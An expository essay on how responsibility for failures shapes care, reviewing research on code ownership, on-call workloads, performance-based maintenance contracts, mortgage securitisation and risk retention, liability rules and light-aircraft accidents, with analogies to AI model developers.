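Studies of code ownership use records of changes and faults, so they do not depend on self-reports. They test whether components have more faults when the top contributor made a smaller share of the changes, or when there were more minor contributors. A minor contributor is someone who made less than a set share of the changes, such as 5%. For example, if one developer made 60 of a component's 100 changes, another made 30 and ten others made one each, the top contributor's share is 60% and there are ten minor contributors.

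*Don't Touch My Code!* (Bird, Nagappan and colleagues, 2011) found that code ownership was related to both faults before release and failures after it in Windows Vista and Windows 7. The number of minor contributors to a component was strongly correlated with defects even after the researchers allowed for the component's size, complexity and amount of code change, according to the summary in *U Owns the Code That Changes and How Marginal Owners Resolve Issues* (2023). This is probably because people who rarely work on a component know less about it.

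*An Analysis of the Effect of Code Ownership on Software Quality* (Gall, Devanbu and colleagues, 2010) compared Windows Vista with two open-source projects, the programming tool Eclipse and the Firefox browser. Ownership was most strongly related to failures in Vista, less strongly in Eclipse and least in Firefox. The more a project worked in an open-source style, the more team size seemed to matter instead of ownership.

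In *Code Ownership in Open-Source Software*, Foucault, Falleri and Blanc tested whether avoiding minor contributors was good general advice by studying seven open-source Java projects, and their results raised doubts. In a follow-up, *On the Usefulness of Ownership Metrics in Open-source Software Projects*, Foucault, Teyton and colleagues (2015) found a relationship between ownership and quality, but concluded that nobody had yet proved that ownership measures add anything to other available measures.

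In *Code Ownership and Software Quality* (2015), Greiler, Herzig and Czerwonka again studied Microsoft, this time looking at four major products. They confirmed the correlation and used ownership to predict which files contained at least one bug. The median precision was 0.74 and the median recall 0.38. At those rates, for every 100 files with a bug, the method would flag about 51 files, of which 38 would have a bug, and miss the other 62 files with bugs. It worked better on whole directories, with a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.60. These figures are good enough to help a manager decide where to send reviewers, but they do not measure how many bugs clearer ownership would remove.

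*Examining Ownership Models in Software Teams* (2024), a more recent replication, covered nine projects at one company, Brightsquid. It reports a correlation of only 0.17 between the number of minor contributors and the number of bugs, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. But components in which one developer did a large share of the work had better code, as in earlier studies.

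*Code Ownership* (2024) suggests that the results conflict partly because researchers measure ownership differently. If one developer writes 1,000 lines in a single change and another makes 50 one-line corrections, the second is the main owner when researchers count changes, but the first is when they count lines. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, since a component that keeps failing may attract extra developers to repair it.

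Even consistent results would be only indirect evidence for "you build it, you run it", because these studies measure who wrote the code, not who is responsible for running it. Someone who has been on call for a service for years but wrote only 3% of it counts as a minor contributor. The studies do support one part of the argument, that knowing a piece of software well helps people avoid breaking it. *U Owns the Code That Changes* is closer to operations because it examines how long repairs take. It found that marginal owners resolved issues more slowly when the code was of low quality, which is a reason to send alarms to the people who know the code.

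AI assistance makes authorship an even less reliable guide to who understands the code. In its 2025 survey, DORA estimated a 78% probability that developers who used AI more felt no less ownership of their code. But developers can feel responsible for code without understanding it, and whoever responds to an alarm at night needs to understand it.

### The costs of being on call

Being on call is a burden even when nothing breaks. At Google, an engineer who must respond to a major outage within five minutes has to stay within arm's reach of a laptop and cannot travel. An engineer with a 30-minute limit can run a quick errand.

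Google aims for no more than two incidents per shift so that engineers have time to follow up on each one. Suppose an incident takes six hours, including finding its cause and preventing a repeat. Two incidents take 12 hours, but five take 30, which is more than anyone can do in a shift. An engineer with five incidents restores the service and moves on to the next alarm, and the unrepaired faults cause more alarms later. Google describes a hypothetical team that planned for two incidents per shift but regularly had five. It rarely had time for a proper follow-up, and some of its engineers left for quieter teams.

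Overload therefore defeats the purpose of putting developers on call. They have to respond to failures and can see what went wrong, but they have no time to change the product. A start-up with three engineers becomes overloaded much sooner than Google does.

Stanke reports that in the 2022 DORA survey, teams with highly reliable services were also 1.6 times less likely to suffer from burnout. Reliable services may prevent burnout, rested teams may build more reliable services, or good management may cause both. In any of these cases, a company that puts developers on call for a service that fails constantly should expect some of them to burn out.

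On-call work also takes time away from new features. If a team of six always keeps one member free for alarms, it loses a sixth of its capacity for other work. Supporters reply that somebody has to do this work anyway, and that a separate operations team costs money and adds delays. PagerDuty said it made the change partly to release software faster. Google addresses fatigue by compensating on-call work outside normal hours with money or time off, and by capping that compensation so that engineers do not take on too many shifts. These replies are reasonable, but they depend on a company having enough staff and being willing to slow down when alarms multiply.

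Tired engineers can also reduce the number of alarms without reducing the number of failures. Evernote stopped sending alarms for many low-level technical signals and focused on those that reflect users' experience, such as how quickly its service responds. Its engineers slept better and spent less time on problems that would have gone away on their own. This change was sensible because the remaining alarms still covered the failures that users noticed. Another team could raise its alarm thresholds until only complete outages set one off, and its record would also improve, but its users would be worse off.

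### Failures that raise no alarm

An alarm needs a rule that software can check, such as "more than 1% of requests have failed". Machine-learning systems often fail in ways that no such rule covers, as in the case of the man who took bromide.

Suppose a hospital uses a model to flag patients with dangerously high blood sugar, and its laboratory switches from milligrams per decilitre to millimoles per litre. A dangerously high reading of 360 now arrives as 20. The model was trained on the old units, so it treats 20 as a low value and does not flag the patient. Every request still succeeds on time, so the error budget is untouched and the engineer on call gets no alert.

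Rollback would not help either. In the checkout example, the team's own release had caused the failure, so the old version worked. Here a change in the data caused the failure, so the previous version of the model would make the same mistake. The repair should be made in the connection to the laboratory's system, which another team may own.

Teams that run such models can watch for indirect signs of trouble, such as a change in the average input or a sudden fall in the number of patients flagged. Either check would catch the change of units, since the readings are suddenly 18 times smaller. Slower changes, such as a gradual rise in the age of a hospital's patients, are harder to catch. Checks strict enough to detect them also produce more false alarms. With 2,000 checks a day and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the engineers would get 20 false alarms a day, far above Google's limit of two incidents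 per shift. Looser checks would produce fewer false alarms but miss more real failures.

It can also take longer to confirm that an AI model has made a mistake or that a fix has worked. The checkout team knew within minutes that payments were failing and that its rollback had worked. It may take days to learn whether a model was right about a patient, and the ward staff may learn this rather than the engineers. A bank may wait years to learn whether the borrowers its model approved repay their loans. By then the engineers may have changed the model several times, which makes it harder to trace a mistake to its cause.

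Repairs to a model are less certain too. The checkout team could test its new code with enough simulated shoppers to reach the connection limit. A team that retrains a model to correct one kind of answer also has to check many others, because training can change answers unrelated to the original fault.

All of this is harder with a foundation model that writes text, because it has no single number to watch and often no single right answer. The developer of a hospital's drafting assistant could ask the hospital how often nurses rewrite the drafts and look into any sudden increase. But in the hospital pilots, clinicians had to edit nearly every draft, so a draft that recommended a dangerous ointment would not have stood out.

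## Evidence from service contracts and loan sales

An airline can pay for engine maintenance in two ways. Under a time-and-materials contract, it pays for labour and parts each time an engine goes to the workshop. Under a performance-based contract, it pays the manufacturer for every hour the engine flies, and the manufacturer covers the repairs. Rolls-Royce sells both and calls the performance-based version "Power by the Hour".

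An engine that normally flies 3,000 hours a year misses about 290 flying hours if it spends five weeks in the workshop. Under a performance-based contract with a hypothetical rate of $200 per flying hour, the manufacturer would lose $58,000 in fees and also pay for the repair. Under a time-and-materials contract, it would bill the airline for the repair. The performance-based contract therefore gives the manufacturer the same reason to avoid breakdowns as the bundled builder has in Hart's model. Rolls-Royce records when each engine comes off an aircraft, so researchers can compare failures under the two contracts, which they cannot do with the software companies' accounts.

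### Rolls-Royce engines under two contracts

Guajardo, Cohen and colleagues (2012), in *Impact of Performance-Based Contracting on Product Reliability*, estimated that engines were 25–40% more reliable under performance-based contracts. A 2009 version of the paper puts the gain at 10–25% and shows how much the result depends on a statistical correction.

The 2009 version uses maintenance records from July 2002 to July 2007. The researchers excluded four of the nine engine models in the records because those models had only performance-based contracts. The remaining 763 engines belonged to 62 customers and were removed from their aircraft 1,076 times. About 79% of the engines had performance-based contracts. The researchers measured reliability by the average flying hours between removals, counting removals for both failures and scheduled checks.

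The raw averages favoured the old contracts. Engines under time and materials flew 3,712 hours between removals, against 3,369 for engines under performance-based contracts. The gain appears only once the analysis allows for the fact that customers chose their own contracts:

| Comparison | Extra flying hours between removals under performance-based contracts |
|---|---|
| Raw averages | −343 |
| Adjusted for engine model and age | −255 |
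| Also corrected for customers' choice of contract | +790 |

An airline that works its engines hard has more to gain from a performance-based contract, which covers all repairs. Its engines would need more repairs under any contract, so simply comparing repair rates between contract types makes performance-based contracts look worse than they are.

The correction estimates two equations together. The first predicts which contract an engine has from its model and the size of the customer's fleet. The median customer had nine engines under performance-based contracts and two under time and materials. The second predicts the hours between removals from the contract and the engine's model and age. Estimating them together allows unrecorded reasons for choosing a contract to be correlated with unrecorded causes of wear. The estimated correlation was −0.455, so customers who were keener on performance-based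 contracts than the first equation predicted tended to have engines that came off sooner.

This is reasonable, but the estimate is not very precise. When Guajardo and colleagues allowed for similarities among the same customer's engines, the 90% confidence interval for the gain ran from 32 to 1,548 hours, and the p-value was 0.086, above the usual 0.05 threshold. When they used the fleet size itself instead of its logarithm, the estimated gain was 699 hours and the p-value rose to 0.36. The estimates were positive in nearly all the variations they tried, which is some evidence of a gain.

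The correction also assumes that fleet size affects reliability only through the choice of contract. If large airlines have better mechanics or fly easier routes, the method could wrongly attribute the resulting reliability to the contract. The sample leaves out engines that were never removed during the five years, and it does not track any customer switching from one contract to the other.

The published paper says its results fit two explanations: more frequent scheduled maintenance and better care at each workshop visit. Either would mean that Rolls-Royce made the engines more reliable by maintaining them better, not by redesigning them. The 2009 version called redesign perhaps the most important thing a supplier could do for reliability, but did not test its effect. The comparison was also badly suited to detecting that effect, because Rolls-Royce would probably fit an improved part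 to engines of the same model under both contracts, leaving the difference between the two groups unchanged.

So the study provides evidence that a supplier maintains a product better when it bears the cost of failure, which is a narrower claim than the one often made for operational responsibility. It provides little evidence about whether the supplier also designs a better product. For a model developer, the closest equivalent of maintenance is monitoring and correcting a released model, rather than training a safer model from the start.

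### When the customer takes less care

Similar contracts for hospital scanners had the opposite result. *Contracting in Medical Equipment Maintenance Services* (Chan, de Véricourt and Besbes, 2019) examines 712 MRI and CT scanners that one manufacturer sold between 2008 and 2012. Each came with a standard warranty, usually lasting a year. When it ended, 74% of the hospitals chose full protection, in which the manufacturer covers all repairs for a fixed annual fee. Another 21% chose a basic plan and paid for labour and parts at each repair.

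The warranty period offered a good way to account for the choice of contract. All hospitals had the same incentives during that period, so differences in failures reflected the scanners and how hospitals used them. The researchers matched scanners with similar warranty records and then compared them under the two plans.

Full protection increased failures by 33%, visits by the manufacturer's engineers by 80%, their hours of work by 54% and the cost of spare parts by 125%. In the raw data, scanners under full protection had 80% more reported failures than those under the basic plan (1.37 a month compared with 0.76). Matching reduced this gap to 33%, so much of it came from differences between the hospitals or their scanners, but the remaining effect is still substantial.

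Chan and colleagues suggest that hospitals took less care of their scanners once someone else paid for repairs. The manufacturer also became more willing to send an engineer for problems it could have solved remotely. Hospitals with free repairs may also have reported faults that others would have tolerated. Because the study counts reported failures, this would make their scanners look less reliable than they were, though the extra calls would still add to the cost of service.

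Rolls-Royce earns its fee only when an engine flies, while the scanner manufacturer receives its annual fee even if the scanner is out of order. Full protection still gives the manufacturer a reason to save on repairs, but it removes much of the hospital's reason to avoid them. An airline with a performance-based contract doesn't pay for repairs either, but it still has a reason to avoid them because a grounded wide-body aircraft can cost it hundreds of thousands of dollars a day.

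In theory, the best contract depends on whose effort is hard to secure. In a model by Roels and colleagues, which the scanner study describes, the basic plan works best when only the customer might neglect the equipment, and full protection works best when only the supplier might. A contract that pays for performance works best when both might. With a hospital's drafting assistant, both the hospital and the AI developer might neglect their part. If the developer paid for every harmful message, the hospital would have less reason to give its nurses time to check the drafts.

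CDA-AMC's *Maintenance Service Agreements for Imaging Equipment* (2022), a report from Canada's drug and health technology agency, warns that long service contracts can also make it harder for a hospital to switch manufacturers, which increases its dependence on the current one. A supplier that knows its customer cannot easily leave has less reason to worry about losing the business through poor service.

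Suppliers can also improve their results by choosing easier work. Performance-based contracts for substance abuse treatment, for example, gave providers an incentive to take on less severely ill patients (Shen 2003, cited by Guajardo and colleagues). A developer whose pay depends on its model's rate of harmful answers could similarly avoid hospitals and seek customers who use the model to write advertisements. This would improve the developer's record without making hospitals any safer.

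*Signaling New Product Reliability with After-Sales Service Contracts* points out that earlier research showed the advantages of performance-based contracts for established products, whose reliability all parties knew. The supplier of a new product, however, may know far more about its faults than the buyer. Buyers of foundation models are nearly always in this position, because developers replace the models every few months. By the time buyers have a good record of one model's failures, they may be using its successor.

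### Roads, tunnels and hospitals

Public-private partnerships for public works are closer to the original argument about bundling, since one firm designs the facility and then runs it, but researchers have measured their results less. Hoppe and Schmitz review case studies of these partnerships and find mixed evidence on whether they encourage innovation.

In California, a private consortium introduced tolls that vary with the time of day on the express lanes of State Route 91, which work well against peak congestion. In France, officials had argued for 30 years about how to complete the A86 ring road around Paris until a private firm ended the dispute with a deep tunnel under the palace of Versailles. Partnerships have also shortened construction times for transport projects. In hospital partnerships, however, firms had a reason to avoid adaptable designs.

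Hoppe and Schmitz explain these differences with a model in which a firm can innovate twice, during construction and during operation. The firm has an extra reason to build well if a better building makes later improvements more valuable, because it expects to earn more from operating it. But if a better building leaves less to improve, the firm loses future income by building it, as with the adaptable hospital, which would need fewer paid alterations.

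The same reasoning applies to a developer that sells both a model and the services around it. The developer gains from building in better records of how the model reached an answer, because they would make its monitoring service more useful. But it would lose its monitoring business if the model needed no monitoring.

A government's threat to punish poor construction by giving the firm less work later may be weak, because both sides may gain by renegotiating once the facility exists. A firm that expects this has less to fear. Hoppe and Schmitz show that a government may then prefer a technically inferior project because it leaves less to renegotiate. A hospital that has built its routines around one developer's model could also find its threat to leave weakened, because the developer may expect it to renegotiate instead.

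These cases show that builders who also operate can come up with good ideas, but not how often they do. The tolls and the tunnel are successes that people chose to write about, and we can't compare the A86 tunnel with a similar one built under a traditional contract. The Rolls-Royce and scanner studies compare hundreds of similar machines, so they are better evidence of what a contract changes, though they cover maintenance rather than construction.

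### Lenders that sell their loans

Mortgage lending is the reverse case, in which the builder, here the lender, passes later costs on to someone else. Before the financial crisis of 2008, many American lenders sold their loans soon after making them. The buyers pooled thousands of loans and sold investors securities backed by the borrowers' payments, a process called securitisation. In subprime lending, which serves riskier borrowers, the securitised share rose from less than 30% in 1995 to over 80% in 2006. A lender that expects to sell a loan has less reason to check that the borrower can repay it, because someone else will bear the loss, a problem known as moral hazard.

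Lenders may sell different loans from those they keep, so comparing the two groups would not settle whether this happened. *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2010) instead used a rule of thumb based on FICO, a credit score by which American lenders rate borrowers. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two large government-sponsored buyers of mortgages, had advised caution with borrowers who scored below 620, and private investors adopted the same rule.

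A borrower with a credit score of 621 is hardly different from one with 619, but according to this account the lender can sell the 621 loan more easily. Investors can see the score but not whether the lender checked how secure the borrower's job is. If being able to sell a loan makes lenders careless, they should check the borrower at 621 less carefully, and more of those loans should default.

Keys and colleagues examined more than a million home-purchase loans from 2001 to 2006. They concentrated on loans with little documentation of the borrower's income or assets, because a lender's own enquiries matter most there. More than twice as many securitised loans had credit scores just above 620 as just below it. The loans just above 620 also defaulted more often within two years, although their borrowers had slightly better scores. The difference was 10–25% of the average default rate of 5%,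 or roughly half to one percentage point.

Two further tests supported their explanation. Among loans with full documentation, the number securitised doubled at a score of 600, but defaults did not change significantly. This makes sense if investors could already learn from the documents most of what a careful lender would have found out. The second test used laws against predatory lending that New Jersey and Georgia passed in 2002 and 2003, which made securitisation harder. The differences at 620 shrank while these laws were strictly enforced and returned soon after their repeal.

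Bubb and Kaufman (2011), in *Further Investigations into the Origin of Credit Score Cutoff Rules*, explain the jump at 620 differently. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had required lenders to use credit score cutoffs in their lending decisions, and widely used lending software included the 620 rule. Lenders therefore checked applicants below 620 more closely and rejected more of them. Borrowers at 619 had passed a stricter test than those at 620, so they defaulted less often, whether or not the lender meant to sell the loan.

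The disagreement is about what makes a loan "easier to sell". Keys and colleagues looked at the number of securitised loans, and their main data included only those loans. Suppose lenders make 1,000 loans at a score of 619 and 2,000 at 621, and sell 90% of each. The number sold jumps from 900 to 1,800, but a lender deciding how carefully to check an applicant has the same 90% chance of selling the loan at either score. Bubb and Kaufman used data that included loans lenders had kept, and found that defaults jumped at 620 but the share of loans sold did not.

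They found similar jumps among loans from 2008 and 2009, after the private securitisation market had collapsed, and among loans too large for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy. The number of loans that lenders kept also jumped at 620. By the original study's logic, lenders would then have had more at stake just above the cutoff, so the extra defaults there would be evidence against loan sales as the cause.

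Bubb and Kaufman also question the evidence from state laws, because the laws could reduce defaults directly. Georgia's law, for example, required lenders to certify that borrowers had received counselling before taking certain loans. They also object to studying only loans with little documentation, since deciding how many documents to ask for is part of checking a borrower.

In a reply, the original researchers reported that in one lender's data the share sold did rise at 620, by 1.7 percentage points from a base of over 90%. Defaults rose by 10 points from about 12%. Bubb and Kaufman find it implausible that such a small change in sales caused such a large change in defaults. The share of loans the lender kept, which was under 10%, fell by at least a sixth, but a near doubling of defaults would still be a large effect for a change of that size.

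Keys, Seru and Vig later used data on both securitised and bank-held loans in *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization* (2012). They again found an effect in subprime loans with little documentation, through the share of loans sold and the time it took to sell them. Bubb and Kaufman had found no economically significant difference in time to sale at a credit score of 620.

The jump at 620 is therefore poor evidence that selling loans made lenders careless, though Bubb and Kaufman's objection does not show that selling was harmless. Both sides accept that closer checks led to fewer defaults. They disagree about whether lenders checked more closely because they had more to lose or because a rule required it. If Bubb and Kaufman are right, a fairly crude rule, spread through software, changed how lenders across the country behaved without making them bear more of the losses.

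### Rules that make sellers keep a share

After the crisis, lawmakers tried to restore the missing incentive by requiring sellers to keep part of the losses, a rule known as risk retention. The American Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires the firm that assembles the loans for a securitisation, called the sponsor, to keep at least 5% of the credit risk. The European Union introduced a similar 5% minimum in 2011.

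The American rule exempted about 60% of the market for commercial mortgages, which finance properties such as offices, shops and apartment buildings. In *The Impact of Risk Retention Regulation on the Underwriting of Securitized Mortgages*, Furfine (2018) measured how loans subject to the rule changed when it took effect, relative to the exempt loans.

The loans became safer and more expensive. Their interest rates were about 0.47 percentage points higher, which adds about $47,000 a year on a $10 million loan. Borrowers could also borrow about 3.6 percentage points less of a property's value, or about $540,000 less on a $15 million property. Furfine also found that the loans ran into trouble less often than exempt loans with similar recorded terms, which suggests that lenders chose them more carefully in ways the records do not show.

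Lenders seem to have hurried loans into securities in the months before the rule took effect, so the loans sold before and after it may differ for reasons other than greater care. The sponsor could also pass the riskiest part to one or two specialist investors instead of keeping it. These investors had to examine every loan in the pool and hold their investment for at least five years. Inspection by outsiders with money at stake may explain as much of the improvement as the sponsor's own share does.

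Sah and Singh (2025), in *The Effect of Risk Retention Rules on CMBS Loan Underwriting*, studied 63,153 commercial loans securitised between 2010 and 2019. Like Furfine, they found that loans became safer, with smaller loans relative to property values and more income to cover the payments. But they found that risk retention went with lower interest rates, whereas Furfine found higher ones. Either result is possible, because holding part of the risk costs the sponsor money, which pushes rates up, while safer loans merit lower rates. The balance of these effects may differ between the two studies, which used different samples; Sah and Singh included loans from government-backed programmes. It is fairly well established that the rule made loans safer, but it is unclear who paid for it.

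Some of the best evidence on how retention works comes from Europe. Hibbeln and Osterkamp (2020), in *The Impact of Skin in the Game on Bank Behavior in the Securitization Market*, followed 2.4 million home loans in 156 securitisations. They included only lenders that had issued some deals with retention and some without. Lenders could still issue deals without retention after 2011 if they sold only to investors outside the EU. This let the researchers compare how the same lender treated similar loans at the same time, depending on whether it had a stake in them.

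Lenders took much better care of loans in which they had a stake. They were about three times as likely to update a borrower's credit rating or revalue the property. These loans were 58% less likely to fall seriously behind on payments, and those that did were 40% more likely to recover. Hibbeln and Osterkamp estimate that having a stake reduced losses by about €112 per loan per year, or €1.75 million a year for an average deal.

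Like Rolls-Royce with its engines, the lender took better care of a product it had already delivered. In every deal in the sample, the lender still collected the payments and dealt with borrowers in difficulty. It could call a borrower who missed a payment and agree on a new schedule. A lender with the same 5% stake but no contact with the borrower would have had the same incentive but no way to act on it.

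Hibbeln and Osterkamp found no sign in the recorded loan characteristics that lenders had put their better loans into deals with retention, and EU rules forbid lenders to pick out bad loans for sale. They also used a second statistical method to check that retention was the cause. Unrecorded differences between the loans could still explain these results, but only if they were large.

A stake in the losses helps only if the firm recognises the danger. Furfine notes Willen's argument that financial firms made the crisis worse by holding too much property risk themselves, not too little. If so, many of them had plenty to lose and still misjudged house prices. A developer that badly underestimates its model's dangers could similarly release it in good faith and suffer large losses.

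### Losses that leave the record

A 5% share may seem too small to change much, but a larger share can cause a different problem. *Does Skin in the Game Align Incentives?* (Broxterman, Cordell and colleagues, 2025), a Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia working paper, examines a type of security in which sponsors keep about 18% on average. These securities finance short-term loans on commercial properties, mostly apartment buildings, whose owners plan to renovate them or find new tenants. The sponsor makes the loans, sells the safer notes to investors and keeps the part that takes the first losses.

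A test protects the investors by comparing the value of the loans with the notes that investors hold. If the ratio is too low, interest that would have gone to the sponsor goes to repaying investors instead. Suppose a pool has loans of 100 and investors hold notes of 82, so the ratio is 1.22, and the test requires 1.20. If one loan of 10 gets into trouble and a new appraisal reduces its value by 4, the ratio falls to 96/82, or 1.17, and the sponsor's income stops.

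The sponsor can avoid this by buying the loan out of the pool for the full 10. The pool then records the loan as repaid in full and passes the test, while the sponsor takes the loss of 4 on its own accounts. The sponsor would probably have borne that loss anyway, because it holds the part that takes the first losses. The purchase mainly protects the sponsor's income and the pool's reputation.

Broxterman and colleagues found that such purchases help explain the market's excellent reported results. By 2024, 12.6% of loans in fixed pools and 8.4% in actively managed pools were delinquent, but rating agencies downgraded fewer than 3% of the securities between March 2020 and August 2025. The sponsors' own share outperformed the American stock market by more than 20%.

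Sponsors can also delay the appraisal. In one pool of 59 loans worth $1.66 billion, the terms of 42 had changed by June 2025, yet appraisals had reduced the recorded value by only $18.5 million. The researchers estimate a ratio of about 1.21, just above the threshold. They calculate that reappraising all the modified loans could increase the reduction to more than $275 million, which would lower the ratio to about 1.02, far below the threshold.

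The effect is strongest where the sponsor has the most control. In some managed pools, the sponsor's affiliates both collected payments and handled troubled loans. By the study's measure, loans in these pools were about 80% less likely to default as their first sign of trouble, and about 40% more likely to have their terms changed, than loans in pools with independent firms. These sponsors also bought out more loans than others did when an unusually large share of a pool was in distress.

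Buying a bad loan at its full price protects the investors, and changing a loan's terms may give a good project time to recover, so sponsors who do these things aren't necessarily cheating their investors. Risk retention is working in the sense that the sponsor pays for bad loans. But the investors lose the information that a bad loan would have given them, and their protection lasts only as long as the sponsor can afford the purchases. If many loans fail at once, the sponsor may run out of money when investors most need the protection.

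The European lenders also had a stake in their loans and control over them, so some of their improvement could have the same cause. EU rules let them restructure a loan after selling it, which can make late payments disappear from the record. However, Hibbeln and Osterkamp also found smaller final losses when loans defaulted, which a new payment schedule alone would not produce.

An AI developer could do something similar by settling complaints privately. The injured person might receive fair compensation, and the developer would have a strong reason to correct the model. But other hospitals using the model would not know to check their own drafts, and anyone who judged the developer by its public record would think the model safer than it was.

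### What the successful cases have in common

The engines and the European mortgages showed the clearest gains. In both cases, people could count the outcome, one party was responsible for each failure, and the supplier had access to the product while it was in use. Foundation models usually meet these conditions for outages but not for harm.

Flying hours are a good basis for paying an engine maker because a broken engine doesn't fly. Developers that charge for each request to a hosted model already have a similar arrangement, since they earn nothing while the service is down. But they earn as much when the model recommends the wrong ointment as when it gives a correct answer. A bad mortgage can look sound for years, but eventually the borrower misses a payment, which lender and investor can both recognise.

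Each engine came from one manufacturer, whose engineers could take it apart to find the worn component. A lender had approved each mortgage. With the scanners, both the hospital's handling and the manufacturer's maintenance affected the number of failures, and making the manufacturer pay for repairs made things worse. Failures of the hospital's drafting assistant are even harder to trace, because they may come from the model, the records software or the nurse's check, and a patient's complaint does not show which.

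Access mattered because it let the supplier act before a small problem became an expensive one. Rolls-Royce could schedule an extra check, and a European bank could revalue a house or call its owner. A developer that hosts its own model can at least change it for all its customers at once, which no engine manufacturer can do. The publisher of an open-weight model can neither check nor change a copy running on a hospital's own servers, even if it would pay to prevent the next failure.

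## What legal liability does to the care of builders and users

A hospital can bargain with its software supplier over price, uptime and who pays for mistakes. The patient who reacted to the ointment has no contract with the supplier or the model's developer. Liability law determines whether the patient can make them pay anyway, and this affects how much care each takes.

### One careful party, then two

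Suppose an accident would cost the victim $100,000, and only the builder of the product can make it less likely. The builder can choose among three levels of care.

| Builder's care | Cost of care | Chance of an accident | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 10% | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Moderate | $3,000 | 4% | $4,000 | $7,000 |
| High | $6,000 | 2% | $2,000 | $8,000 |

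Moderate care is best for society, but a builder that never pays for accidents will take none. Under strict liability, the builder pays whenever its product causes harm. It then bears the cost of both care and accidents, so it chooses moderate care. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. If courts require moderate care, the builder can spend $3,000 on care and owe nothing, or spend nothing on care and expect to pay $10,000 in damages, so it also chooses moderate care.

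Now suppose the user can also read the instructions and check the product before each use, which costs $500 and lowers the chance of an accident by two percentage points. To keep the example simple, the builder takes either moderate care or none.

| Who takes care | Cost of care | Chance of an accident | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | 10% | $10,000 | $10,000 |
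| User only | $500 | 8% | $8,000 | $8,500 |
| Builder only | $3,000 | 4% | $4,000 | $7,000 |
| Both | $3,500 | 2% | $2,000 | $5,500 |

If the builder must compensate the user in full for every accident, the builder takes care but the user gains nothing by spending $500, so the total is $7,000. If the builder owes nothing, only the user takes care, and the total is $8,500.

Splitting the loss between the builder and the user can lead both to take care. If the builder pays 60%, taking care saves it $3,600 and costs $3,000, while taking care saves the user $800 and costs $500. This works because each chooses only whether to take care. When both can also choose how much care to take, no split gives both a strong enough reason to be careful, which is the problem Holmstrom described in teams.

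Courts can also refuse compensation to careless users. A user who skipped the check would then save $500 but face a 4% chance of losing $100,000, an expected loss of $4,000. Both the builder and the user would take care, as long as the court can find out what the user did.

### When a firm cannot pay

A builder weighs liability differently if it can't pay for all the harm it may cause. Shavell (1986) points out in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that a firm with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability the same as a $30,000 one, since it can't lose more than it has.

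Suppose the builder in the first table has $40,000. Under strict liability, taking no care costs it 10% of $40,000, or $4,000. Moderate care costs $3,000 plus 4% of $40,000, or $4,600, so the builder takes none. Under a negligence rule it still takes moderate care, because spending $3,000 on care removes the whole expected payment of $4,000. In this example, the builder takes moderate care under strict liability only if it has more than $50,000, and under negligence only if it has more than $30,000, so a builder with $20,000 takes no care under either rule.

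Such a firm may also enter a business it should stay out of. Shavell's example is an electric utility with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. The same could be true of a start-up that sells medical software, and even of the largest AI developer if its model could contribute to a catastrophe.

A firm with few assets has little reason to buy liability insurance. If the firm with $30,000 bought cover for $100,000, seven-tenths of its premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on victims. Governments can make insurance compulsory. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that this tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and to weaken care when they can't. An insurer can check that a factory has sprinklers and lower its premium accordingly, but it may not be able to tell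 how well the factory trains its staff, so an insured owner has less reason to train them.

In 2001, Texas began requiring oil and gas drillers to buy private insurance for damage beyond their own assets, and insurers set premiums partly by each firm's safety record. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), violations of water protection rules then fell noticeably among small drillers and hardly changed among large ones, as the theory predicts. In the underlying study, *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) found that most of the production small firms gave up went to larger firms with better environmental records. Some of the improvement therefore came from driving out the worst firms rather than making them more careful.

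Large firms can also pass their liabilities to small ones. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, found that American oil and gas companies often transfer low-revenue wells, especially to low-revenue firms. The wells produce similar amounts afterwards, but the new owners are less likely to plug them, which leaves a risk to the environment. The Ford School of Public Policy's *Large, profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks* (2026) notes that the transfers may also save costs, so avoiding liability need not be the only motive. An AI developer could similarly leave risky uses to small application builders that would go bankrupt after one large claim.

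### Light aircraft after 1994

In most industries a change in liability changes how builders and users behave at the same time, and researchers can't tell the two effects apart. American light aircraft are an exception. By the early 1990s their makers could be sued over any aircraft they had ever built, and thousands from the 1930s and 1940s were still flying. In 1994 the General Aviation Revitalization Act ended makers' liability, with a few exceptions, for small aircraft more than 18 years old. Pilots' associations had lobbied for the law because manufacturers were leaving the market, even though pilots would lose the right to sue.

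Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used the cutoff at 18 years to measure how pilots and owners responded. A maker can't redesign an aircraft it sold 18 years ago, so a sudden change in accidents at that age should come from the people who fly and maintain it. Tabarrok reports in Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013) that the probability of an accident fell by about 13.6% at the cutoff, mainly because people flew a little less and made modest changes to the kind of flying they did.

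In an earlier version of the paper, Helland and Tabarrok (2008) put the fall in accidents at about 11%, from 7.4 a year per 1,000 aircraft to 6.6. They estimated it in two ways, using the fact that about 70% of aircraft were already over 18 when the law passed and lost their cover at once, while younger ones lost it when they reached that age. The two estimates were almost the same. When they repeated the analysis as if the law had passed in 1987, they found no fall. A narrower comparison of aircraft aged 17 and 19 showed a fall of about 15%, but it was not statistically significant.

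The 2008 version also reports that night flying, which is more dangerous, fell by an estimated 67% among aircraft without cover, and that owners retired more of their aircraft. These figures come from a survey that included only two years after the law and gave averages for each model. To study precautions, the researchers looked at accidents that investigators blamed on weather alone, since the pilots involved should resemble pilots in general. After the law, these pilots were more likely to have worn seat belts, filed a flight plan and had the aircraft inspected within the past year.

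It is striking that compensation made any difference, because pilots have an obvious reason to avoid crashes whoever pays for them. In the 2008 version, the decline was entirely in minor accidents, which made up only 12% of the total, and the estimate implied that these had almost vanished. Helland and Tabarrok considered that decline too large to be believable, and its size also casts doubt on their calculation that the law prevented about 58 deaths a year. The published version also reports a notable decline in major accidents that didn't involve mechanical failure. In both versions, some of the improvement came from people not taking flights that had some value to them.

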